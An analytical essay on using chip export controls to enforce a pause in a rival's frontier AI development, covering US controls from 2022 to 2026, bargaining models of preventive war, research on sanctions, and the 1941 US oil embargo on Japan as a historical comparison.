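# Conflict and escalation risk from using chip denial to hold back a rival's AI

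## What chip denial is and how it could be used to enforce a pause

Chip denial means stopping a state from buying, renting or making the advanced chips needed for frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time). The United States has partially denied chips to China since October 2022, on military grounds and to keep its own industry ahead. Some researchers who believe that advanced AI could escape human control think chip denial could also help enforce a pause in frontier development. The states that jointly control the chip supply chain (the coalition) could agree to pause, then withhold chips from a major power that refused to join (the excluded state) so that it had to pause too.

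The excluded state would almost certainly be China, which has nuclear weapons, claims Taiwan and treats AI as central to its economic plans. It might well see the cut-off as economic warfare. The two precedents most often cited are the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 and the chip controls on Russia since 2022, but neither is an exact fit.

### Where the supply can be cut

Training an AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, until its outputs improve. This takes so much arithmetic that an ordinary processor would need centuries, so developers spread the work over graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on tens of thousands of them, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. The same kinds of chip then run the finished model for its users. The computing power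 available for training and running models is usually called compute. How many chips a developer needs depends on how good each one is, on the size of the model and its data, and on how long the developer is willing to wait. A country with worse chips can therefore partly make up for them by using more chips and waiting longer.

No country makes an advanced AI chip from start to finish. American firms, mainly Nvidia followed by AMD, dominate design, and the design software they use is also largely American. A chip factory, called a fab, then prints the design onto silicon. To print the finest patterns, the fab needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it has never sold one to China. Japanese and American firms supply much of the other equipment.

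The fabs are the tightest chokepoint in the supply chain. The industry labels manufacturing processes in nanometres, which are no longer really measurements, but smaller numbers indicate faster chips that use less power. Most leading AI chips come from processes of 7 nanometres or smaller (The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the great majority of these chips, mostly in Taiwan, and Samsung in South Korea is the main alternative. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory, and Micron in the United States makes the rest of the best grades. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor.

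Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning it is so concentrated that whoever controls it can cut others off. Rented computing is harder to cut off, because a company that owns no chips can pay for time on chips in somebody else's data centre, and a data centre can be built anywhere with land and electricity. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had recently added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

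On paper, a coalition would need at least the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, plus the cooperation of whichever countries host the data centres. But the United States claims legal authority to act with fewer partners. It treats TSMC and other foreign firms as subject to its export rules because they use American machinery and software. Silicon's *US Orders TSMC To Halt AI Chip Sales To China* describes this doctrine in connection with one such order. The doctrine gives the United States near control over every chokepoint, as long as its allies tolerate it.

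### American controls since 2022

The Commerce Department began in 2022 by sending letters to Nvidia and AMD that blocked sales of AI chips to China. It issued general rules on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, says they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The bureau strengthened the rules on 17 October 2023, among other things by barring exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China.

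In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometres or better to customers in mainland China. The research firm TechInsights had found a TSMC part inside the Ascend 910B, then Huawei's most powerful AI chip, although Huawei had been under American restrictions for years. A rule of 2 December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the export controls, and extended American jurisdiction over goods made abroad (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

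The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days, in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how fabs and packaging firms should check whose chips they were making. The AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licensing system that capped most countries' imports at the equivalent of nearly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, with no cap for eighteen close partners. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and nothing replaced it for a year and a half.

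The bureau announced the replacement rule on 15 November 2026, filed it for public inspection on the 16th and brought it into force on the 19th. The rule affects three routes by which a Chinese company could still get advanced compute without buying a controlled chip. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes them, the company could rent compute, have chips diverted through another country, or design its own chips and pay a foreign fab to make them.

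The rule sets a threshold for renting. Anyone who sells advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The unit multiplies a chip's peak rate of operations, in trillions per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. The seller has to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, and a data centre's refusal to provide enough information creates a presumption that the seller knew. Centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule does not cover data centres inside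 the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

To prevent diversion, the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for recipients headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where the exception covers only preapproved entities.

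The legal basis for the part on renting is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and that it lobbied for a statute giving it power over such services. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 wording already covered rented compute. If a court disagreed, this chokepoint, already the weakest, would become weaker.

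The third route closed fastest. Fabs could previously treat a Chinese customer's design as uncontrolled if they tested it and found its computing power low enough. They must now presume that the affected designs need a licence. TSMC halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained an American licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in the report carried by The Straits Times. Those customers can generally still order at 28 and 40 nanometres if the chip uses neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Samsung also suspended some shipments. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, so the change is a real loss for them. It leaves China's own fabs as the main source of Chinese-designed AI chips.

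### Three aims, one tool

A government can refuse to ship the same chip for quite different reasons, and the reason determines how strict the refusal has to be.

How strict chip denial must be depends on its purpose. A state that wants to slow a rival's military can tolerate a good deal of leakage, since every chip kept from a weapons laboratory helps a little, and it can keep selling to harmless buyers. A state that wants to keep a lead can let the rival go on improving, and even buy older chips, as long as the gap stays open. A state that wants to enforce a pause has to keep the rival below an absolute level of capability, whatever the gap between them, and one hidden or overlooked project with enough compute defeats the purpose.

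The existing controls serve the first two aims. The 2022 and 2023 rules state the military aim explicitly. The commercial and strategic aim appears in the announcement of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which calls the United States "the global leader" in the field and commits it to promoting American technology around the world. No government has used chip controls to enforce a pause, and American conduct has been hard to reconcile with one. The November rule provides for case-by-case review of licence applications, whereas a pause would require refusing them outright. Washington has also reversed itself on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, and it approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional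 figures in Al Bayan's *الكونغرس يكشف تناقضات سياسة تصدير التكنولوجيا إلى بكين* (2026). It is unclear how many of them arrived.

### The proposal to enforce a pause through chips

The fullest case for the third aim comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Under "Light-Touch", they leave development largely to companies, much as they do now. Under a "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence first and holds others back, partly through export controls. Under "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers slow one another's projects by threatening to sabotage them. Barnett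 and Scher favour the fourth, "Off Switch and Halt", in which states build the legal and technical means to stop frontier AI everywhere and eventually use them, possibly for decades.

Chips are the main lever in that last scenario because advanced training takes many of them, large collections are hard to hide, they can be counted, and few firms make them. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that this may not last. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, and a country that builds its own chip industry can no longer be denied chips.

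They are less definite about who should stop first. They suggest that the United States could halt alone for a while and use the time to negotiate if its lead is large, but that the pause has to include China from the start if the lead is small. They also mention, in a single sentence, that it "may be more politically viable" for the United States to force other countries to halt first, but they do not develop this coercive version. They rate the risk of war as low under Off Switch and Halt and high under both the National Project and the Threat of Sabotage. The low rating is for a globally coordinated halt, with international legitimacy among its listed advantages, so it can't be assumed to apply to a halt that some states impose on another.

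To impose chip denial, the coalition would stop selling the excluded state finished chips, memory, lithography machines and spare parts. It would also close its fabs to the state's chip designers and its data centres to the state's companies. These measures act on new supply, so chips already in the country would keep running and domestic fabs would keep producing. To stop those as well, the coalition would need to know where the chips are and how they are being used, which normally requires inspectors and therefore the excluded state's consent. Denial alone therefore seems more likely to limit growth in the state's computing power than to halt its AI development, at least for the first few years.

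The institute's later work relies much more on consent. In November 2025 Scher, Barnett and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which the United States and China lead the coalition together. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster stronger than 16 H100s. By comparison, the American rule lets a foreign data centre provide Chinese companies with compute worth 12 million units before the new licence requirement applies. That is about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ sixteen-bit operations per second at peak. At 40 per cent of peak, a plausible rate for a large training run, it would reach the treaty's ceiling in under six weeks. Controls tight enough to enforce such a pause would need far lower thresholds than any now in force.

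### What an excluded state could do in return

A rival could respond to chip denial, in order of increasing severity, with protest, trade retaliation, sabotage of data centres or the chip supply chain, or military force. China's Commerce Ministry threatened trade retaliation within days of the November rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Escalation means a move from one of these responses to a more damaging one.

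## Why cutting off a rival can raise or lower the risk of war

Chip denial changes how strong each side expects to be in a few years. That can give the excluded state a reason to fight before it falls too far behind. It can also remove the coalition's reason to fight, if the coalition would otherwise have used force to stop the rival's rise. Political scientists have studied both possibilities for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and one bargaining model covers both.

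### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states in a dispute could both gain by agreeing in advance on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce. If one of them has a 70 per cent chance of winning a territory outright, a settlement that gives it about 70 per cent of the territory leaves both better off than war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that an explanation of war therefore has to show what prevented such a settlement. Showing that a state expected to gain from war is not enough, because a settlement could have given it the same gain without the losses of fighting.

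Secrecy can keep rivals from settling a dispute peacefully. Leaders know more about their own forces than their rivals do, and they have reason to exaggerate, so rivals discount what they say. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's army was better than Russia believed, but Japan could not prove it without revealing its plans, and Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria.

Chip denial raises a different difficulty, the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it once the other is stronger. A rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer its declining rival generous terms. But the rival knows that the rising state will be able to demand new terms in a few years, and that no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. The declining state may then prefer a preventive war, which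 it starts because it expects to be weaker later. As Fearon points out, it may fear the peace terms it will have to accept even if it does not fear an invasion. This can happen without either side misjudging the other's intentions, because the problem is what the stronger state will be able to do.

Fearon gives Germany in 1914 as an example. German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon argues that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

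In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that war becomes rational when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus in a single round of bargaining. This surplus is the amount saved by avoiding war, which equals everything there is to divide minus the sum of what each side could secure for itself by fighting. The two sides have time to adjust their terms during a slow shift, but not during a large and rapid one.

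### A worked example

In a simple model, two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, such as control of a region. Governments care less about later gains, so each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before. Holding the prize forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If the states fight, the winner keeps the prize for good.

Call the declining state's chance of winning p1 if it fights now and p2 if it fights next year or later, and let c be what a war costs it. It does better by fighting now if

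p1/(1 − 0.9) − c > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, p2/(1 − 0.9) − c)

The left side is the value of fighting now, which is the chance of winning times 10, minus the cost. The right side is the most the declining state can hope for from peace. The 1 is this year's whole prize, the most the rising state can hand over today. From next year, the rising state will concede only enough to make a war not worth starting, which is the amount the declining state could then expect from a war, p2 × 10 − c. If that amount is negative, the rising state can safely offer nothing, so the formula uses zero instead. Multiplying by 0.9 converts next year's value into today's.

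The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China.

| Chance now (p1) | Chance later (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Fighting now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 1.9 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

When war costs 1, it becomes the better choice for the declining state once its later chance of winning falls below about 43 per cent, a drop of seven points. Such a small drop is enough because the loss of power is permanent, while the rising state can make only this year's concession before it gains the upper hand.

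Raising the cost of war has a less steady effect. Tripling it from 1 to 3 does not prevent war in the third row, because a costlier war also weakens the declining state's threats next year, so that state can expect less from waiting. But once the cost passes 4, the declining state never gains by fighting, no matter how far its chances are about to fall.

Powell thinks that treating war as a fixed loss understates the damage, because the more patient a government is, the more it values the future prize and the less a fixed loss matters by comparison. He prefers to assume that fighting destroys a share of the prize. On that assumption, two very patient and evenly matched states should never fight a preventive war that would destroy a third or more of what they are disputing. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy that much. Governments are more likely to still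 have an incentive to use limited force, which destroys less, provided that their leaders believe they can keep it limited.

### When the excluded state is the one in decline

If the coalition kept developing AI while denying chips to China, China would be the declining state. The coalition could offer China good terms on trade or territory, but it could not easily promise to leave China alone after several more years of AI progress. Fearon notes that the rising side can limit its own new strength, or hand some of it over, to remove the motive for attacking it. European powers sometimes let one another take territory as compensation for that reason. A coalition could do something similar by restraining its own AI developers or sharing some of its compute with China.

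Chips complicate the bargaining because selling them strengthens the rival for the next negotiation and withholding them weakens it. Land can have the same effect. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell, building on a later model of Fearon's, shows that the two sides can avoid war by continuing to adjust, as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only a little. The danger comes from a single concession that shifts it a lot. Chips are easy to sell in small batches, so they would ordinarily suit gradual bargaining. But if a certain amount of compute were enough for a decisive breakthrough, the batch that brought the rival to that amount would matter far more than the others.

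In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that relying on trade can make a state more or less likely to go to war, depending on whether it expects the trade to continue. Liberal scholars had long argued that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it. Realists, who stress competition for power, replied that dependence on foreign supplies makes a state insecure and tempts it to seize what it needs. Under Copeland's trade expectations theory, a state that relies on imports and expects them to continue has a lot to lose by going to war. If it expects them to stop, it foresees its own decline, and fighting soon may look better than fighting later. Copeland explains Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 largely in these terms.

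The trade a state expects therefore matters more than the trade it has now. A country that buys a million AI chips a year but expects an embargo next spring could be more dangerous than one that buys none but expects sales to resume. Likewise, Washington's recent approvals of chip exports to China would reassure Beijing only if Beijing expected them to continue. If a coalition announced a pause lasting decades, the excluded state would have reason to expect no advanced chips for that long, even if the coalition allowed this year's shipments.

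The theory's weakness is that expectations are hard to observe, and a historian who knows that a war broke out can usually find pessimistic ones from before it. It is also unclear how much further a cut-off would lower China's expectations. Matthew Pottinger points out in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that in 2014, eight years before the American controls, China's State Council set the goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030. If Beijing never counted on lasting access to foreign chips, losing them would be less of a shock than the lost imports suggest.

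### How denial could prevent a war

The same bargaining model supports the opposite conclusion if the coalition is the declining side. In *Sanctions and Preventive War*, McCormack and Pascoe (2017) argue that sanctions can slow a shift in power that would otherwise lead to a preventive war. They present a formal model and discuss two cases in which governments used sanctions to destroy an adversary's military capability. On this account, sanctions can succeed without winning any concession, because their purpose may be to preserve the status quo.

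A serious argument for chip denial is that it could make a preventive attack less likely. If the coalition's governments came to believe that a Chinese AI project would give Beijing lasting dominance or escape everyone's control, and they had no peaceful way to slow it, some would consider attacking the data centres. In the worked example, a coalition whose chance of winning was about to fall from 50 to 20 per cent would gain by fighting. If denial held its chance at 45 per cent, it would gain by keeping the peace. Anyone who objects that denial is provocative has to compare it with what a frightened coalition would do without it, which might be worse than selling chips and taking no other action.

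*Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of research by McCormack and Pascoe, reports that moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or overly destructive ones can raise it. A possible reason, based on the bargaining model, is that weak sanctions fail to stop the shift in power that frightens the state imposing them, while very destructive ones put the target into decline instead. If both sides start with an even chance of winning and war would cost each of them 1, denial keeps the peace only if it leaves the coalition's later chance of winning between about 43 and 57 per cent. Real governments could not measure the balance of power that precisely. Denial strict enough to enforce a pause is also towards the destructive end, because it has to hold the excluded state below an absolute ceiling. Its effect on the balance would still depend on what the coalition's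 own developers were doing.

Another argument relies on ordinary military deterrence. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argued in Asia Times in January 2026 that the main reason for the United States to keep its AI lead is to discourage a Chinese attack on Taiwan or Japan. China can manufacture far more than the United States, he wrote, so the United States would have to win through better technology in a short, limited war. He admitted that nobody knows exactly how language models would help in such a war, but thought the uncertainty would itself make Beijing hesitate. He hoped a delay of five or ten years would give time for a less aggressive leader to replace Xi Jinping, for China's population to age, or for India to become a counterweight.

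Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, makes a similar claim. The company wants to lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months through tighter chip controls and measures to stop Chinese laboratories from copying the outputs of American models. In the paper's favourable scenario for 2028, this lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. The company also expects a close race to pressure both sides to neglect safety. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in this policy. The paper asserts the deterrent effect without examining whether the prospect of falling behind might lead Beijing to act sooner.

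That omission matters because deterrence depends on how strong each side is today, while a preventive motive depends on how the balance of power is changing. A state that expects to lose a war this year will usually wait, but only if waiting does not make its position worse. Smith's five or ten years of peace depend on leaders in Beijing seeing delay as tolerable. In Anthropic's good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which could persuade them otherwise. A lead that stayed about the same size would deter just as well and give them less reason to act early.

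Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, proposed keeping China dependent on imported chips rather than cutting off the supply. Comparing chips to oil, he wanted to stop China from becoming the equivalent of OPEC, the exporters' cartel, and he would restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. China would then have to weigh the loss of its imports before attacking Taiwan. In Copeland's terms, this policy leaves China with trade it can expect to keep if it stays at peace. Full chip denial would give up that leverage, since a coalition cannot threaten to stop sales it has already stopped.

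Holding a rival back for a long time can also raise the risk of war. Powell describes how a state can go to war when it tires of spending money every year to deter an attack and decides that a single attempt to remove the threat would be less of a burden. A coalition that spent decades policing smugglers, foreign data centres and a growing Chinese chip industry, while also arming against retaliation, might eventually be tempted to attack for the same reason.

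### Sanctions and military conflict in the statistics

Researchers have tried to settle the question by looking for a connection between records of sanctions and records of military conflict between states. Some argue that sanctions and conflict each lead to the other. Sanctions might also draw in countries outside the original dispute, if those countries saw a weakened state as an easier target.

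Such a connection is a reason for caution, but it does not show that sanctions cause fighting. Governments impose sanctions on states with which they already have serious disputes, and those are the states they are most likely to fight anyway. Researchers can compare sanctioned pairs of countries with similar unsanctioned pairs, but they cannot fully observe how close each pair was to war when the sanctions began. Di Lonardo and Tyson, in *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, call this selection problem "insurmountable" for research on whether sanctions work.

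If, as McCormack and Pascoe argue, governments use sanctions where a preventive war is otherwise likely, sanctions and conflict will appear together in the data even if every set of sanctions lowers the risk. The data could also mislead in the opposite direction, making sanctions look safer than they are. Some sanctions never happen because the threat of them is enough, and others because the sender fears retaliation, so the recorded cases are unrepresentative.

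Studies of this kind also tend to count militarized disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as battles. More of these disputes does not necessarily mean more wars between great powers, which are too rare for much statistical work. Overall, the statistics give some reason to expect more military friction after a chip cut-off, but they cannot show how much of it the cut-off would have caused.

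### Superintelligence and the size of the shift

Trade and economic growth usually change the balance of power slowly, but superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at almost everything) might change it quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that one state gains a decisive advantage before others can respond. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

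In the worked example, that would reduce the declining state's later chance of winning to nearly zero. Waiting would then be worth 1, while fighting now would be worth 4. If superintelligence also made the prize more valuable, the same cost of war would deter less. The commitment problem would be about as severe as possible, because a state with that kind of advantage could safely break any promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post prompted by *Rationalist Explanations for War*, similarly argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence.

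Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would go to war over a rival's AI. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and policymakers who regard it as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. An attack might also fail to destroy the rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop activity that looks harmless from outside. The advantage that superintelligence would give is also disputed. Fearon, in later work on AI, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to erode any lead.

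On the other side, Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was already in an intelligence explosion. But governments can't count AI capability as they count missiles, and existing tests of it are unreliable, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead. The problem of secrecy would then add to the commitment problem. A false belief that a disarming strike had become possible could also make both sides quicker to attack in a crisis.

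For now, these doubts probably keep the preventive motive weak. The motive would grow as superintelligence came to seem more realistic, which is also when a coalition would be most likely to want a pause. An excluded state that lost its chips then would have to guess whether the coalition's own laboratories had stopped. It might expect to lose little power if they had, but if they had not, it could face a larger shift in power than any state has ever expected.

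## The 1941 oil embargo on Japan and how far the comparison holds

On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the United States, a country with roughly ten times its industrial strength. The American government had frozen Japan's assets a little over four months earlier, and American oil exports to Japan had stopped soon afterwards. People who warn that chip denial could start a war usually have this case in mind, and Copeland applies his trade expectations theory to the same case.

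### From export licences to the freeze

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. By 1941 the war had killed 180,000 Japanese soldiers, and Japan still had no way to end it. Japan wanted an empire partly to free itself from foreign suppliers, but the fighting used so much fuel and metal that Japan became more dependent on them (Record 2009, *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*).

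The United States tightened its export controls in stages. In January 1940 it ended its commercial treaty with Japan. That July, Congress gave President Franklin Roosevelt the power to restrict exports needed for national defence, and he stopped sales to Japan of aviation gasoline, some lubricants and certain grades of steel and scrap iron. In September he extended the ban to all scrap iron, which Japan's steel mills relied on. The same month Japan signed the Tripartite Pact, an alliance with Germany and Italy that it hoped would keep the United States from interfering. The United States added iron ore and steel to the controls in December, and copper in January 1941.

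Ordinary oil stayed off the list, although State Department officials knew the Japanese military was using it. They noted that many Japanese licence applications openly described gasoline as fuel for army or navy aircraft, and that Japan had bought more than twice its usual pre-war quantity of lubricating oil in 1940. They let the trade go on because they feared what Japan would do without it. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* explained that an embargo would tend to push Japan into attacking British or Dutch colonies, at a time when the American armed forces were not ready to fight in two oceans. Other oil producers had also refused to join an embargo unless Washington promised them military help. Roosevelt, too, told his diplomats in October 1940 that cutting off the oil would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

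On 2 July 1941, at a conference in the emperor's presence, Japan's leaders approved a move into southern Indochina, a French colony, and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Roosevelt offered on 24 July to guarantee Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if the colony became neutral. Japanese troops moved in the next day, which put them within reach of British Malaya and the Dutch oilfields. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, against the advice of his chief of naval operations.

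### How officials turned the freeze into an oil embargo

Roosevelt did not mean the freeze on Japanese assets to stop all trade. He told his interior secretary that it was a "noose around Japan's neck", which he would jerk now and then. Japanese oil buyers now needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury licence to release the dollars to pay for the oil.

Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, wrote to President Roosevelt on 31 July to ask what the policy was. *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt* recommended banning oil products good enough for aircraft and limiting the rest to the amounts normal in 1935–36. The committee that handled frozen funds would hold oil applications for the time being, then grant licences in line with that policy. Roosevelt wrote "SW OK. FDR" on the letter.

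The next day Welles (1941) notified customs officials that a general licence for oil exports no longer covered Japan, so each shipment would need its own licence. A New Zealand newspaper ran the headline *NO OIL FOR JAPAN*, although its report explained that the order still allowed pre-war quantities of ordinary grades (Nelson Evening Mail, 1941). America's partners were also unsure what the order would do. When asked in the House of Commons on 5 August whether Japan's oil would stop in practice as well as in theory, a British minister replied that the governments were still consulting (UK Parliament, 1941).

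Under the Treasury's procedure of 7 August, officials planned to refuse oil shipments that lacked an export licence, which implied that they might allow others (Treasury Department, 1941). But they were still considering whether Japan should pay from its frozen accounts while it had other money in the Americas. By 11 August the State Department had issued export licences for some oil, on condition that the Treasury licensed the payment. According to Record, Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, and Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, used their control of this procedure to turn down every request. Both had wanted harsher sanctions for years.

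Historians disagree about how deliberate the embargo was. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024) sets out the two standard accounts. Irvine Anderson blamed a "bureaucratic tangle" that kept the leaders' intentions from taking effect, while Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson for imposing an embargo on his own authority. Both agree that Roosevelt had meant some oil to keep flowing.

After returning from meeting Winston Churchill in August, Roosevelt learned that no oil was moving, and he let the embargo stand. His reasons are unclear. Record suggests that a reversal might have looked like a retreat, that Roosevelt may have decided war was coming anyway, or that he needed the anti-Japanese members of his cabinet to support his policy in Europe.

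### How long Japan's oil would last

Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil, and 75 to 80 per cent of those imports came from the United States, which therefore supplied roughly 70 per cent of all the oil Japan used. The United States produced 63 per cent of the world's oil in 1940. The Dutch East Indies produced only 3 per cent, but it was the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs, and the Dutch had joined the freeze. Together, the American, British and Dutch measures cut Japan's foreign trade by between half and three-quarters.

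Record puts Japan's stockpile at no more than 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, and a major campaign would have used it faster. Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor soon after the freeze that the fleet had enough for a year and a half under war conditions, or until about the beginning of 1943. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's planning board, said on 6 September that the liquid fuel stockpile would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use. In November Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, said the military had enough oil for two years.

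These forecasts differ by more than a year, and some army leaders thought there was enough oil to fight with. Still, the forecasts limited how long leaders in Tokyo could debate. Naval officers also wanted to start before the favourable season for operations passed, so a delay of a few weeks could become one of many months while the oil stock ran down. *Data commentary*, published by JACAR, Japan's centre for historical records on Asia, describes a growing belief in the army that the country would run out of resources, and lists a 12 September speech in which the war minister told students to save fuel.

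### The choice in Tokyo

In June and early July, Japan's leaders had argued over whether to move south, improve relations with Washington, or attack the Soviet Union, which Germany had just invaded. After the freeze, they could accept American terms, wait while their oil stocks fell, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

A second imperial conference, on 6 September, decided that Prince Konoye, then prime minister, could continue negotiating while the armed forces prepared to be ready for war by the end of October. If the talks looked hopeless by early October, the government would decide whether to go to war. According to *Japan's Decision for War*, by the US Army historian Louis Morton, Konoye apparently did not regard this as a decision for war, but Tojo, then war minister, did. The conference also set Japan's minimum terms. The United States and Britain would have to stop helping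 China, promise not to strengthen their bases in the region, and resume trade. Japan would promise not to use Indochina as a base for advances anywhere except China.

Konoye wanted to meet Roosevelt in person, but the Americans insisted on settling the main disputes first. In October Konoye urged Tojo to temporarily give way on keeping troops in China. Tojo refused, Konoye resigned, and Tojo replaced him on the 18th.

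The new government approved two final proposals on 5 November. Under the first, Japan would leave most of China after a peace treaty but keep troops in some areas for about twenty-five years. Under the second, which postponed the question of China, Japan would withdraw from southern Indochina at once, and the United States would supply oil and stay out of Japan's negotiations with the Chinese government. American officials rejected the first and thought the second amounted to surrender, but the US army and navy wanted more time to prepare. The State Department therefore drafted a three-month agreement that both sides could renew. China protested bitterly, Churchill supported the protest, and the Americans dropped the idea.

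On 26 November Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, gave the Japanese ambassador the document now called the Hull note. Under its terms, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Hull Note* (1941), Japan would withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina and recognise only the Chinese government it was fighting. In return the United States would unfreeze Japanese funds, negotiate a trade agreement and help stabilise the yen. The note did not mention Manchuria, and Japanese leaders feared that "China" included it. Saburo Kurusu, a diplomat sent to help the ambassador, asked whether the note was the reply to Japan's offer of a temporary deal. Hull answered that public turmoil in both countries had left him little choice, according to the *Memorandum Regarding a Conversation Between the Secretary of State, the Japanese Ambassador* (1941).

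The Hull note did not set the attack in motion. Japan's carriers left the Kuril Islands for Hawaii on 26 November, the same day the note was delivered, with a plan that allowed Tokyo to call them back if the talks succeeded. The government made its final decision to go to war on 1 December.

Japan's leaders knew that they could not win a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned Konoye in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year, but had no confidence beyond that. They planned to seize Southeast Asia and a ring of Pacific islands, fortify them, and make recapture so bloody that Washington would accept a settlement. They attacked the United States because the navy believed that it would fight for the British colonies anyway, and because American forces in the Philippines lay beside the route to the oil. They never planned to invade it.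 Army planners had preferred to take Malaya first and the Philippines later, hoping to delay American entry.

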